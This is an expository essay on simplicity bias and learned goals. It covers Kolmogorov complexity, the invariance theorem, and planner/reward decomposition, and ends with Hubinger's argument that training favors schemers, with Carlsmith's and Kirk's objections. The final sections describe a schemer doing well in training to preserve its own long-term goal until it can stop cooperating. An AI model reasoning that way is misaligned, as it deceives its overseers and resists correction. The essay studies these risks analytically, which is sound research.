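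In Mingard's clause networks, norm and volume can disagree. Copying the first of seven bits takes one literal, so its smallest first-layer norm is 1. The function that outputs 1 only if all seven bits are 1 takes seven literals. Suppose the weights are drawn at random for a network with 64 hidden neurons, enough to compute every function of seven bits. To copy the first bit, practically every neuron has to include that bit in its clause with the right sign. Each does so with a probability of about 1/3, so the probability that all 64 do is less than 10^(−30). To compute the other function with the global sign reversed, the clauses have to cover every input except one, and 64 random clauses usually cover most inputs. By a rough calculation, the probability of this function is above 1 in 100,000, so the function with the larger norm is more than 10^25 times as likely.

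## How the choice of programming language affects comparisons between goals

In arguments that training favors simple goals, "simple" often means "having a short program", but the length of a program depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that, by the invariance theorem, changing the language changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Carlsmith observes that discussions of complexity often ignore the language for this reason, but he is unsure when the constant matters, including in arguments about goals. If two goals both have short programs, changing the language can change which one counts as simpler.

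### The invariance theorem

A universal machine U can run the programs of any other universal machine V using an interpreter, a fixed string i. When U reads i followed by a program p, it outputs whatever V outputs for p.

1. Let p be the shortest program for a string s on V. Its length is K_V(s).

2. On U, the string i followed by p is a program for s.

3. The shortest program for s on U can't be longer than that, so K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + |i|, where |i| is the length of the interpreter.

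The same interpreter works for every s. Swapping the machines gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + |j|, where j is an interpreter that runs U's programs on V. The two complexities of s therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter.

Switching machines can change the gap between two strings' complexities by more than it changes either complexity, because one may rise while the other falls. The gap can change by up to |i| + |j|, so a ranking is guaranteed to hold on both machines only if the gap is larger than this sum.

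Suppose each interpreter takes 100 bits. On V, a million coin flips take about a million bits, and a million alternating digits take perhaps 50. Switching to U changes that gap by at most 200 bits, so the coin flips remain far more complex. But if two goals take 200 and 230 bits on V, the second could be anywhere from 170 bits shorter to 230 bits longer than the first on U. The constant becomes negligible for strings that keep growing, but a particular goal has a fixed length. Carlsmith roughly estimates that, in a model that already understands both, an intended goal would take at most about 50 bits more than a schemer's.

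### Two languages for the five cells

In the five-cell example, suppose a goal is a yes-or-no test that the agent tries to make true. "Reach the right-hand end" is true when the agent is in cell 5, and "reach the green square" is true when the agent and the square are in the same cell. Here are two invented languages for writing such tests. Both include "and", "or" and "not". Each has room for 16 words, so each word takes four bits.

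The coordinate language has the words A1 to A5, which test whether the agent is in a given cell, and S1 to S5, which test whether the green square is. "Reach the right-hand end" is one word, A5. "Reach the green square" is 19 words, "A1 and S1 or A2 and S2 or A3 and S3 or A4 and S4 or A5 and S5".

The color language has the words "green", "white" and "black", which test the color of the agent's cell, and the words "left" and "right", which apply the next test to the cell on that side. One cell is green, the other cells are white and the walls are black. "Reach the green square" is written "green". "Reach the right-hand end" is written "right black", because cell 5 is the only cell with a wall on its right.

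| Goal | Coordinate language | Color language |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Reach the green square | 76 bits | 4 bits |

If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the right-hand end is about 5 × 10^21 times as probable as the green square in the coordinate language, but the green square is 16 times as probable in the color language. More training episodes of the usual kind would not change either ratio.

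The result also depends on small details of the vocabulary. Three of the 16 words in the coordinate language are unused. If one of them tested whether the agent and the square are in the same cell, both goals would take four bits.

Neither language can express every program, but a universal machine can incorporate the coordinate language. It reads any program starting with 0 in that language and passes any program starting with 1 to an ordinary universal computer. On this machine, "reach the right-hand end" takes only five bits. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* uses the same trick for another purpose, with a string of a million coin flips as its example. An ordinary machine running a random program produces this string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while a machine that outputs the string whenever its program starts with 0 produces it half the time.

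### The search for a natural machine

Müller's rigged machine seems unnatural, and Müller looked for a mathematical reason to exclude it. The rigged machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate the rigged one. So perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to simulate.

To test this idea, Müller defined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of input, it processes the rest as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. A coin flip determines the bit, unless one of the two bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, in which case the walk uses the other bit. If the fraction of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a stable value in the long run, that value would measure how natural the machine is.

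But the walk doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the nth machine leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−n). A walk starting at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28 percent chance of following it forever.

Some smaller sets of machines give stable frequencies, but none of these sets is uniquely natural. Applying the same computable relabeling to the outputs of every machine in a set gives another set that works equally well. If the relabeling swaps the strings that stand for "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the green square", it also swaps their complexities. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constants will run into this problem.

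Averaging over universal machines still leaves a choice to make, which is how to weight them. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine a weight and updates the weights on a dataset. Young proves that this method can produce exactly the distributions that single universal machines produce, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

When there are finitely many options, such as the 65,536 policies that fit the five-cell training data, a suitable code can make almost any preference look like a preference for simplicity. According to *The Wrong Razor* (2026), every prior that gives each option a nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. The difference comes from rounding code lengths up to whole bits. For example, an option with probability 0.3 gets a two-bit code, which gives it a probability of 0.25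 under the simplicity prior.

### When the choice of machine has lasting effects

A poor choice of programming language does limited harm in pure prediction. A predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior makes at most a fixed multiple of K errors on a computable sequence, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language changes this limit by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such protection. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, however bad, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a universal machine that makes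 this environment very probable.

An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against the threat, because the environment looks normal whether or not the threat is real. The strength of the threat depends on a number ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent gives the threat a probability of about 99 percent. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments.

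Requiring short interpreters in both directions may not exclude such machines. The rigged machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter for the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and that description can be short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine.

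These results show that a prior can influence an ideal agent's beliefs forever if the agent's own behavior never produces evidence against it. The five-cell agent is in a similar position during training, because going right never reveals which of the two goals it has. But the results don't show that training gives networks bad goals, since the ideal agent's goal of maximizing reward stays fixed.

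In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) examines the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. After ten 0s, another 0 is likely on a "natural" machine, but a 1 is likely on a "gruesome" machine, where "ten 0s and then only 1s" has a shorter program than "only 0s". With more data, the two machines' predictions almost surely converge, because each prior assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it.

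But no program can compute these priors exactly, and computable approximations don't always converge. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence to which it gives a probability of zero. One way to construct such a sequence is to add, at each step, the bit that the predictor rates less likely. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and their predictions may continue to differ forever. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff prediction must give up either guaranteed convergence or practical use.

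Even guaranteed convergence would not be enough to identify the five-cell agent's goal, because two priors can lead to the same predictions about everything it does in training but different predictions about what it would do elsewhere.

### Complexity given the agent's world model

One proposed remedy is to measure how much information a goal adds to the agent's world model W, the part of its computation that represents how its environment works. This measure is the conditional complexity K(g | W), the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal g given W as input. Carlsmith considers this kind of measure more relevant than a goal's total complexity, because a capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is.

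This measure uses the agent's vocabulary instead of the analyst's. If the five-cell agent's world model contains both "right-hand end" and "green square", each goal might take only about one word to state. The difference in length between the goals, which is large in the coordinate language and small in the color language, would then disappear.

The invariance constant remains, though, because a program still has to find the right concept in W, and machines can differ in which concepts are easiest to find. The constant now matters more, since the gap between the goals is smaller.

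It would still be reasonable to claim that a goal is complex if the agent lacks the concept for it. An agent that has never distinguished colors would have to learn to do so before it could pursue green squares. But it would no longer follow that an intended goal is complex just because human values take a long time to describe from scratch. Even if the agent already has two concepts, one may still be easier to turn into a goal than the other.

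### The network as the reference machine

Another remedy is to define the measure in terms of the network. In the simplest version, a function f has a length of log₂(1/P(f)) bits. For the ten-weight perceptron that can steer the five-cell agent, "always go right" is 7.7 bits long and "go toward the green square" is 14.5 bits long. But this definition makes the claim that random networks favor simple functions trivially true.

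The ranking still depends on how the network receives its observations. The perceptron's ten inputs give the positions of the agent and the square, much like the words of the coordinate language. Suppose a different perceptron has one input, which is +1 when the square is to the agent's right and −1 when it is to the left. If its one weight and its bias term come from the same bell curve centered on zero, "always go right" and "go toward the green square" each have a probability of 1/4. Without the bias term, "go toward the green square" has a probability of 1/2 and "always go right" is impossible.

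Unlike an invented language, a real agent has a particular architecture and particular inputs, which researchers can examine. A claim about what a given network tends to learn can therefore be justified if it rests on measurements of that network, but not if it rests only on how short the goal's description is in English.

Weight norm avoids the triviality because its definition doesn't involve P(f). But Musat's theorem linking the smallest norm to Kolmogorov complexity concerns very long programs and holds for every reference machine, so we can't use it to choose a machine for ranking short goals. Musat also notes that, on finite data, one can choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity.

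### Simplicity realism

A simplicity realist, in Carlsmith's sense, could reply that reasonable languages all track the same objective simplicity. Carlsmith's impression is that different measures do often reach similar conclusions, though this could have many explanations, including that people tend to give their languages similar primitives. Müller's results also count against realism because they show that the relations among machines don't single out a natural machine, but a realist could look for the standard of simplicity somewhere else.

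Realism would support claims that hold by a wide margin in every ordinary language, such as the claim that an arbitrary list of a million approved states is a more complex goal than "reach the right-hand end". But realism doesn't settle whether coordinates or colors are the better primitives for the five cells, so a realist can believe that one of the two goals is objectively simpler without knowing which.

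### Accessibility from a vantage point

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility to a particular learner. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has memorized it can reproduce it from the words "Text of Hamlet". The paper defines a learner's "information vantage point" as everything the learner can already draw on. Formally, this is a universal machine together with a string q that programs can consult. If the learner has access to a more suitable programming language, q contains that language, and a short program can call it up.

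Their main theorem compares two predictors on data x:

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + O(1)

L is the total prediction loss, measured in bits. M^q is Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and μ_p is a rival predictor with code p. MI^q(p : x) is the information p contains about x beyond what q provides. A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if its code contains extra information about the data. The O(1) constant still depends on the machine, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a machine that keeps it small.

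We can't justify the choice of a language just by pointing out that its bias has worked before. By a counting argument, past problems leave every possibility open for the next one unless the learner already has some bias.

To apply this approach to goals, we have to specify whose vantage point we mean and at what stage of training. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained model's vantage point might consist of common computing primitives, while a pretrained model's might include its training data or weights. The goal "follow instructions honestly" could be very hard to express from the untrained model's vantage point but easy from the pretrained model's, so whether a goal counts as simple could depend on the stage of training.

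Access to more information doesn't necessarily favor any particular goal. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a book there would be as complex as its text, unless some books had special places. Similarly, a world model that made every concept equally accessible would give no goal an advantage.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one of two goals that predict the same actions in training, because their prediction losses are equal. Any preference between them has to come from the prior, and it is not clear that real networks have a prior like M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that wide networks favor functions that much narrower networks can also compute, but they leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs.

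## Simple policies versus simple goals

The function an agent's network learns is its policy, so a bias toward simple functions is, at most, a bias toward simple policies. A conclusion about goals requires the further claim that whatever favors a simple policy also favors a simple goal behind it.

### From a goal to a policy

Suppose an agent acts by planning. Its world model W predicts what each course of action would lead to, its goal g scores the predicted outcomes, and its planner P uses W to look for actions that score well on g. Together the three parts determine the agent's policy π, and

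K(π) ≤ K(P) + K(W) + K(g) + c

This holds because the shortest programs for P, W and g, placed one after another behind a fixed instruction that runs P on W and g, form a program for π. The constant c is the length of that instruction. The shortest program for π is at most as long as this combined program and can be much shorter.

If two agents share a planner and a world model, the one with the shorter goal has a smaller upper bound on K(π), but its policy can still be more complex. In the color language for the five cells, "reach the green square" takes four bits and "reach the right-hand end" takes eight. Yet "always go right", which achieves the longer goal, is a simpler policy than "go toward the green square" by every measure compared so far.

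The inequality also leaves out running time, which can be very long. "Win at chess" is a short goal, and the rules of chess are a short world model. The planner can be short too, since it only has to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose a move with the best guaranteed result. Perfect play therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the program would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

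In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that arguments about learned planners rely on this indifference to running time. Vendrov imagines a network with a fixed budget of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. As far as anyone knows, playing chess well on such a budget requires a lot of stored knowledge about positions, and strong chess networks have millions of weights.

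Even the weights of a large chess network can have low Kolmogorov complexity. If the network learned only by playing against itself, a short program containing the training code and the random seed can reproduce every weight. Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't distinguish a compact player from a bulky one. By measures closer to a network's actual resources, such as the number of weights or gates, the goal "win at chess" is much simpler than a policy that plays well.

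### From a policy back to a goal

The converse, that a simple policy has a simple goal behind it, does not follow in general. One policy fits many goals, so no procedure can always work out an agent's goal g from its policy π. If a short procedure I could do this, the converse would hold, because K(g) ≤ K(π) + K(I) + c.

Some of those goals are very long. Suppose the five-cell agent gets a separate reward for going right in each of the 20 states, and nothing for going left. Each reward is a random positive number that takes 100 bits to write. An agent that always picks the larger reward will always go right, so it has the simplest possible policy even though its goal takes about 2,000 bits to write.

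Every simple policy fits at least one simple goal, which is "do what this policy does". This goal gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy would choose and 0 for any other, so describing it takes only slightly more bits than describing the policy. But the fact that a simple goal fits an agent's policy doesn't show that the agent has that goal.

The agent may have no stored representation of a goal. A network with a positive output bias and zeros everywhere else computes "always go right", and nothing in it represents the right-hand end. An observer could still predict its behavior by assuming that it is trying to get there. That prediction would fail if someone swapped the controls so that "right" moved the agent left. An agent that was pursuing the right-hand end and noticed the change would start choosing "left", while this network would keep choosing "right" and end up at the left-hand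 wall.

Behavior also doesn't determine how detailed a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one that adds another condition. Each added condition takes more bits to state, so the goal's simplicity is undetermined if the number of conditions is.

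### Splitting behavior into planner and reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that we can't work out which of the goals that fit a policy is the right one by taking the shortest combination of planner and goal that produces the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask how a machine could learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every state, so more observation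 can't help.

Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy anyway. All five pairs of planner and reward function in this table, including several odd ones, produce the policy "go toward the green square".

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the shortest route to the highest reward | 1 for reaching the square |
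| Ignores the reward and goes toward the square | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step toward the square, 0 for each step away |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step toward the square, 0 for each step away |
| Finds the shortest route to the lowest reward | −1 for reaching the square |

The top row is the intuitive reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate, because either the planner or the reward accounts for nearly all of the behavior. The bottom row describes an agent that wants to avoid the square but always chooses the worst action for doing so.

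One might expect a preference for short descriptions to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't:

1. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that is compatible with π.

2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. This gives a program for π.

3. Add an instruction to build a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, and pair it with a reward of zero.

4. The new pair is longer than the shortest one by at most c bits, the cost of the added instructions. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs.

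The bottom row needs even less. It puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward, and the signs cancel. Adding or removing them takes a few bits, so a reward function and its exact opposite are always about equally simple.

The result holds for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, those in which c is small. It fails for a language designed to favor the intuitive pair.

The proof shows that the intuitive pair can't be more than c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. It doesn't show that the intuitive pair is longer, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is for humans. They argue that a pair that matches our judgments has to include the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What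 people count as rational also varies between cultures, between individuals and even with the order in which questions are asked.

These arguments show that the intuitive pair is complex, but that is not enough to prove the conjecture. Human behavior is also complex, and a planner with a reward might be the shortest way to produce it. In that case the intuitive pair would be shorter than the degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, but by at most c bits. Its sign-flipped counterpart would still be about as short.

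Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time doesn't solve the problem, since a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

P(f) depends only on the function, so, like the watching machine, it can't distinguish between pairs that give the same policy, however strongly random parameters favor simple functions. Looking inside the trained network can help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and trust his confidence. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and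 calls when she expects to win, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose. This works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest.

For trained agents, the question is how the parameter settings that compute a given policy divide among different internal arrangements. The experiments on P(f) measured the size of a function's whole region in parameter space, but not what share of the settings in that region implement a planner with a goal.

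### When a planner is the shorter description

A planner takes many bits to describe, so an agent with only a few tasks can use memorized rules instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task needs its own 200-bit rule, while a planner takes 5,000 bits and a goal takes 50. Rules for 25 tasks take 5,000 bits, slightly less than the 5,050 bits for the planner and goal. Rules for 26 tasks take 5,200 bits, so with 26 or more tasks the goal-directed agent has the shorter description.

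That figure assumes that one goal covers all the tasks and that the rules have nothing in common. Other assumptions move the break-even point.

| Assumption | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One goal for all tasks, unrelated rules | 26 |
| Each task has its own 50-bit goal | 34 |
| The planner needs 100 bits of facts about each task | 51 |
| The planner needs 10,000 bits of world model that the rules do without | 76 |
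| Each rule after the first takes only 60 bits, because the rules share parts | 82 |

If the planner needed 200 bits of facts about each task, it would never become the simpler option. It also has no advantage in the five cells, because "always go right" already handles all four training states with one instruction.

The length of the goal hardly affects this calculation. Shortening it from 50 bits to 20 leaves the break-even point at 26 tasks. But once there is a planner, the same 30-bit difference could determine which goal it gets. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the 20-bit goal is about a billion times as likely as the 50-bit one.

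The case for planners rests on savings of thousands of bits, while the case for simple goals rests on savings of tens. A rough bias toward compact networks could therefore be enough to produce planners but far too rough to favor one goal over another. Musat's theorem, for example, can't rank two functions whose programs differ by 30 bits out of 5,000.

The calculation also leaves out running time. Vendrov points out that on a fixed budget, computation spent on search could have gone to a better direct policy, and expects search to do better mainly where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes. This objection applies to search, not to goals in general. A thermostat doesn't search, but it compares the room's temperature with a target that anyone can change without altering the rest of the device.

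### General-purpose search as compression

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that training on a wide variety of problems favors planners, specifically ones that accept many goals. Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it.

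Such a process can first solve an easier problem that ignores all but one constraint, then use the solution to narrow its search for a full plan, so it doesn't have to list whole plans and test each one. For example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour in the calendar, then picks a store nearby. Someone in a maze can ignore the walls and start with the paths that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. These shortcuts depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so an agent can reuse them for many goals. By narrowing the search, they also weaken the objection about running time.

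Like Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth expects trained systems to use search because search is a compact way to represent a policy. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Wentworth also gives a reason for the goal to be separate from the search. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. Only a search that accepts any destination can call itself to solve the smaller problem. Wentworth concludes that there is a relatively high chance of finding a reusable search module in trained systems, with an explicit objective as its input.

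Vendrov replied in the comments that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, Vendrov wrote, performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that the free directions in parameter space might not line up with individual parameters. For example, the scaling symmetry of ReLU neurons gives each neuron a free direction without making any of its weights unnecessary.

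Vendrov also thought the point about searches calling themselves applied only to networks that run in a loop, which transformers don't. Transformers that write out intermediate steps have since weakened that objection. Even in 2022, Vendrov said the post had made him think networks were substantially more likely to learn search.

The argument is still weak where it infers that a solution needing few parameters occupies a large region of parameter space. In Mingard's clause networks, a function that needed seven literals could be far more probable than one that needed only one. No one has shown that networks containing a planner occupy more of parameter space than networks that perform equally well using a set of rules.

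### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not choose to sum them up as a goal. Belrose and Pope reject the picture of a search module with a slot for the goal. They also maintain that arguments that count an AI's possible goals depend on what they call goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental in explaining what an agent does.

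Part of their argument is that goal slots are inefficient. They observe that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts, and they quote Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). An agent with fully separate parts has to keep information its current goal doesn't need, in case another goal does, and it can't use tricks that work for only one goal. Many reinforcement-learning agents therefore skip the planner and learn directly which action to take, and a policy learned for one reward may do very badly on another.

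Millidge describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility, and places both humans and powerful networks somewhere between the extremes. The loss of efficiency applies to agents that can switch between arbitrary goals while operating, which is different from designing an agent for any one chosen goal.

This is good evidence against complete separation, but weaker evidence against the partial separation that compression could produce. The agent that breaks even at 34 tasks only needs a planner that accepts goals like those 34. Training a network as a whole also doesn't mean that its parts will end up mixed together, just as evolution selects whole organisms and they still have separate organs.

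Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's explicit objective might reveal little about its behavior. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The classifier's score is an objective, but the result depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If N is very large, they expect the program to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. Knowing that such a system has a simple objective would therefore not help us much in predicting what it does.

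Their deeper disagreement is about whether goals have exact contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots, given that the black dots around it are usually flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the question has no precise answer, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in likely situations. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system, and is not an objective measure.

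The problem in the five cells remains under reductionism. "Always go right" and "go toward the green square" disagree in ten states, and we can ask which policy training produces without mentioning goals. But if a goal is only a summary of a policy, the only simplicity bias is toward simple policies, and a short goal gives us no further reason to expect the behavior that goes with it. For a realist, a short goal could be a further reason, but only if training favors short goals among the networks that earn the same reward, which evidence about functions can't establish.

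Belrose and Pope add in a footnote that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it did not change behavior in any possible scenario. That is true of a network whose parameters stay fixed. But further training changes the parameters, so it could have different effects on two networks that have the same policy but different internal arrangements.

### Evidence that would decide the question

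If an agent's goal is separable, researchers should be able to find the goal's representation in the network, replace it, and see the agent pursue the new goal as skillfully as before. If the agent is a bundle of heuristics, changing one part of the network should alter its behavior in some contexts but not others.

Behavior alone is weaker evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can miss its target while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Signs of planning are not enough either. A checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes internal representations that predict several steps ahead and plans that change when a route turns out not to work. An agent could meet both criteria with a single goal so mixed into its planning that no one could replace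 it with another.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came close to the replacement test with a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Their prompts listed two to four steps for a program to carry out, such as checking a list for palindromes. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers identified 122 whose combined output represented the next step before the model began writing it. They then inserted this output while the model was working on a program in a different language. When the output came from the indentation at the start of the line, the model implemented at least a substantial part of the original step 96 percent of the time, using code suited to the new language.

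The researchers also prevented the other heads in the upper two-thirds of the network from reading the description of the next step. The model still mostly succeeded, so the 122 heads were enough. They weren't essential, though, because preventing only those heads from reading the description reduced performance only slightly. Performance fell sharply when the researchers did the same to a broader set of 250 heads.

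So this model has something like a goal slot, spread over many components, some of them redundant. That counts against the strongest form of the claim that such slots are too complex to arise. But the goals in the experiment came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads its instructions and compares them with its output so far, and they were able to redirect it in the middle of a step by controlling what the heads read. The weights have to contain the machinery for following such a goal, but not the goal itself, so the goal's length can't explain why training found those weights.

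Arguments that simplicity bias leads to unintended goals are about goals that training has put into the weights. Researchers could test for such goals by training agents on more and more tasks that share one goal, never stating it in the observations, and trying to replace the goal at each stage. If compression produces separable goals, replacement should start to work once there are enough tasks. It should take more tasks when the memorized rules share parts or the network has little computation to spare. Researchers could then compare short goals with long ones that earn the same reward to see whether training tends to produce the short ones.

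## The argument that simplicity favors unintended long-term goals

Evan Hubinger presented the best-known argument that simplicity favors dangerous goals in a 2022 talk about schemers, which are models that do well in training in order to serve a long-term goal of their own. The argument assumes that a trained agent has a world model, a planner and a separate goal. Hubinger's best guess is that training produces schemers by default, because a schemer can have a simpler goal than a model with the goal its designers intended.

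### Three kinds of model that do equally well

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. An agent that always runs to the right would fail, for example, because the designers would eventually move the coin. Three kinds of model can still get perfect scores. Hubinger explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible.

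- Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he already has God's values. The corresponding model contains a full specification of the intended goal.
- Martin Luther follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says. The corresponding model has a pointer, extra information that marks one concept in its world model, such as the designers' instructions, as the thing to pursue.
- Blaise Pascal follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell, and would rather be doing mathematics. The corresponding model is a schemer. It does well in training so that it will survive with its own goal intact until it has a chance to pursue that goal.

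Hubinger's argument about these models has four premises:

1. All three need the same world model and the same planner, so they differ in complexity only through their goals.

2. A model that contains the intended goal, or a pointer to it, needs more bits as that goal becomes more complex.

3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training is a good way to achieve nearly all of them. Its goal could be as simple as "gold coins", however complex the designers' wishes are.

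4. Training favors simpler models, so it will tend to produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

This version of the argument applies if repeated training runs converge on roughly the same solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger leans slightly toward the view that they do, and has a separate argument for the case where early training affects the result. In that argument, SGD starts from a model with a rough proxy goal, such as collecting coins in the current episode, and only has to extend that goal over all future time to produce a schemer. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk doubts that this is a small step, because the world model and planner would first need to handle the long term, and some proxies have no obvious long-term version. For instance, "Start wrapping up for the human" is only useful near the end of a task.

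### Does scheming take extra machinery?

Carlsmith questions whether the models would differ only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about why high reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, which might take parameters that the other models don't need. Hubinger answers that the model can do this reasoning while it runs, without extra parameters. Every capable model already has a planner. Given a desire for gold coins and some knowledge of the training process, the planner can work out that the model should do what its designers want for now. A schemer would then need more computation, but not a longer description.

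A preference for fast computation would therefore count against schemers. Hubinger agrees, but doubts that developers can rely on this preference, because it seems to make models generalize badly. The evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. This is a good reason not to pick the smallest network that fits, but it doesn't show that large networks have no preference for shorter computations. A schemer would have to do the extra computation repeatedly during training.

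### What the intended goal costs

Carlsmith points out that the intended goal could be simple, such as "get gold coins on the episode". He also notes that Hubinger has elsewhere described predicting the next token as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. The argument is stronger when the intended goal is something like following instructions honestly and helpfully.

Carlsmith roughly estimates the most parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 percent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

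But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, so the only parameters it could do without are the extra ones that turn that concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, making either one its goal could take the same number of extra parameters.

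Kirk makes the same objection in terms of pointers. To plan how to do well in training, a schemer's planner has to refer to the training objective, so the world model must contain the objective and a pointer to it. An aligned model with the same world model could use that pointer as its goal, so its goal would be about as simple as a schemer's.

Hubinger thinks an accurate pointer is hard to build. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a simple pointer, but this pointer fails if a human raises the duckling, and a better one needs more information. However, a schemer has to identify what the designers want just as accurately, or it would lose reward. Hubinger would reply that the schemer works this out again in each situation, so the weights never have to store the answer. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a capable model stores a good representation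 of the training objective that a goal could point to.

### How long is a pointer?

Some concepts might still be easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a world model as a numbered database in which simple concepts come first. Perhaps the intended goal is at location 12,634, while some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has seven, so the schemer's pointer would be at least seven bits shorter. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to argue that the simplicity of the final model favors scheming. But the argument works only if concepts that are easy to represent are also easy to turn into goals, and the database picture assumes this without giving a reason.

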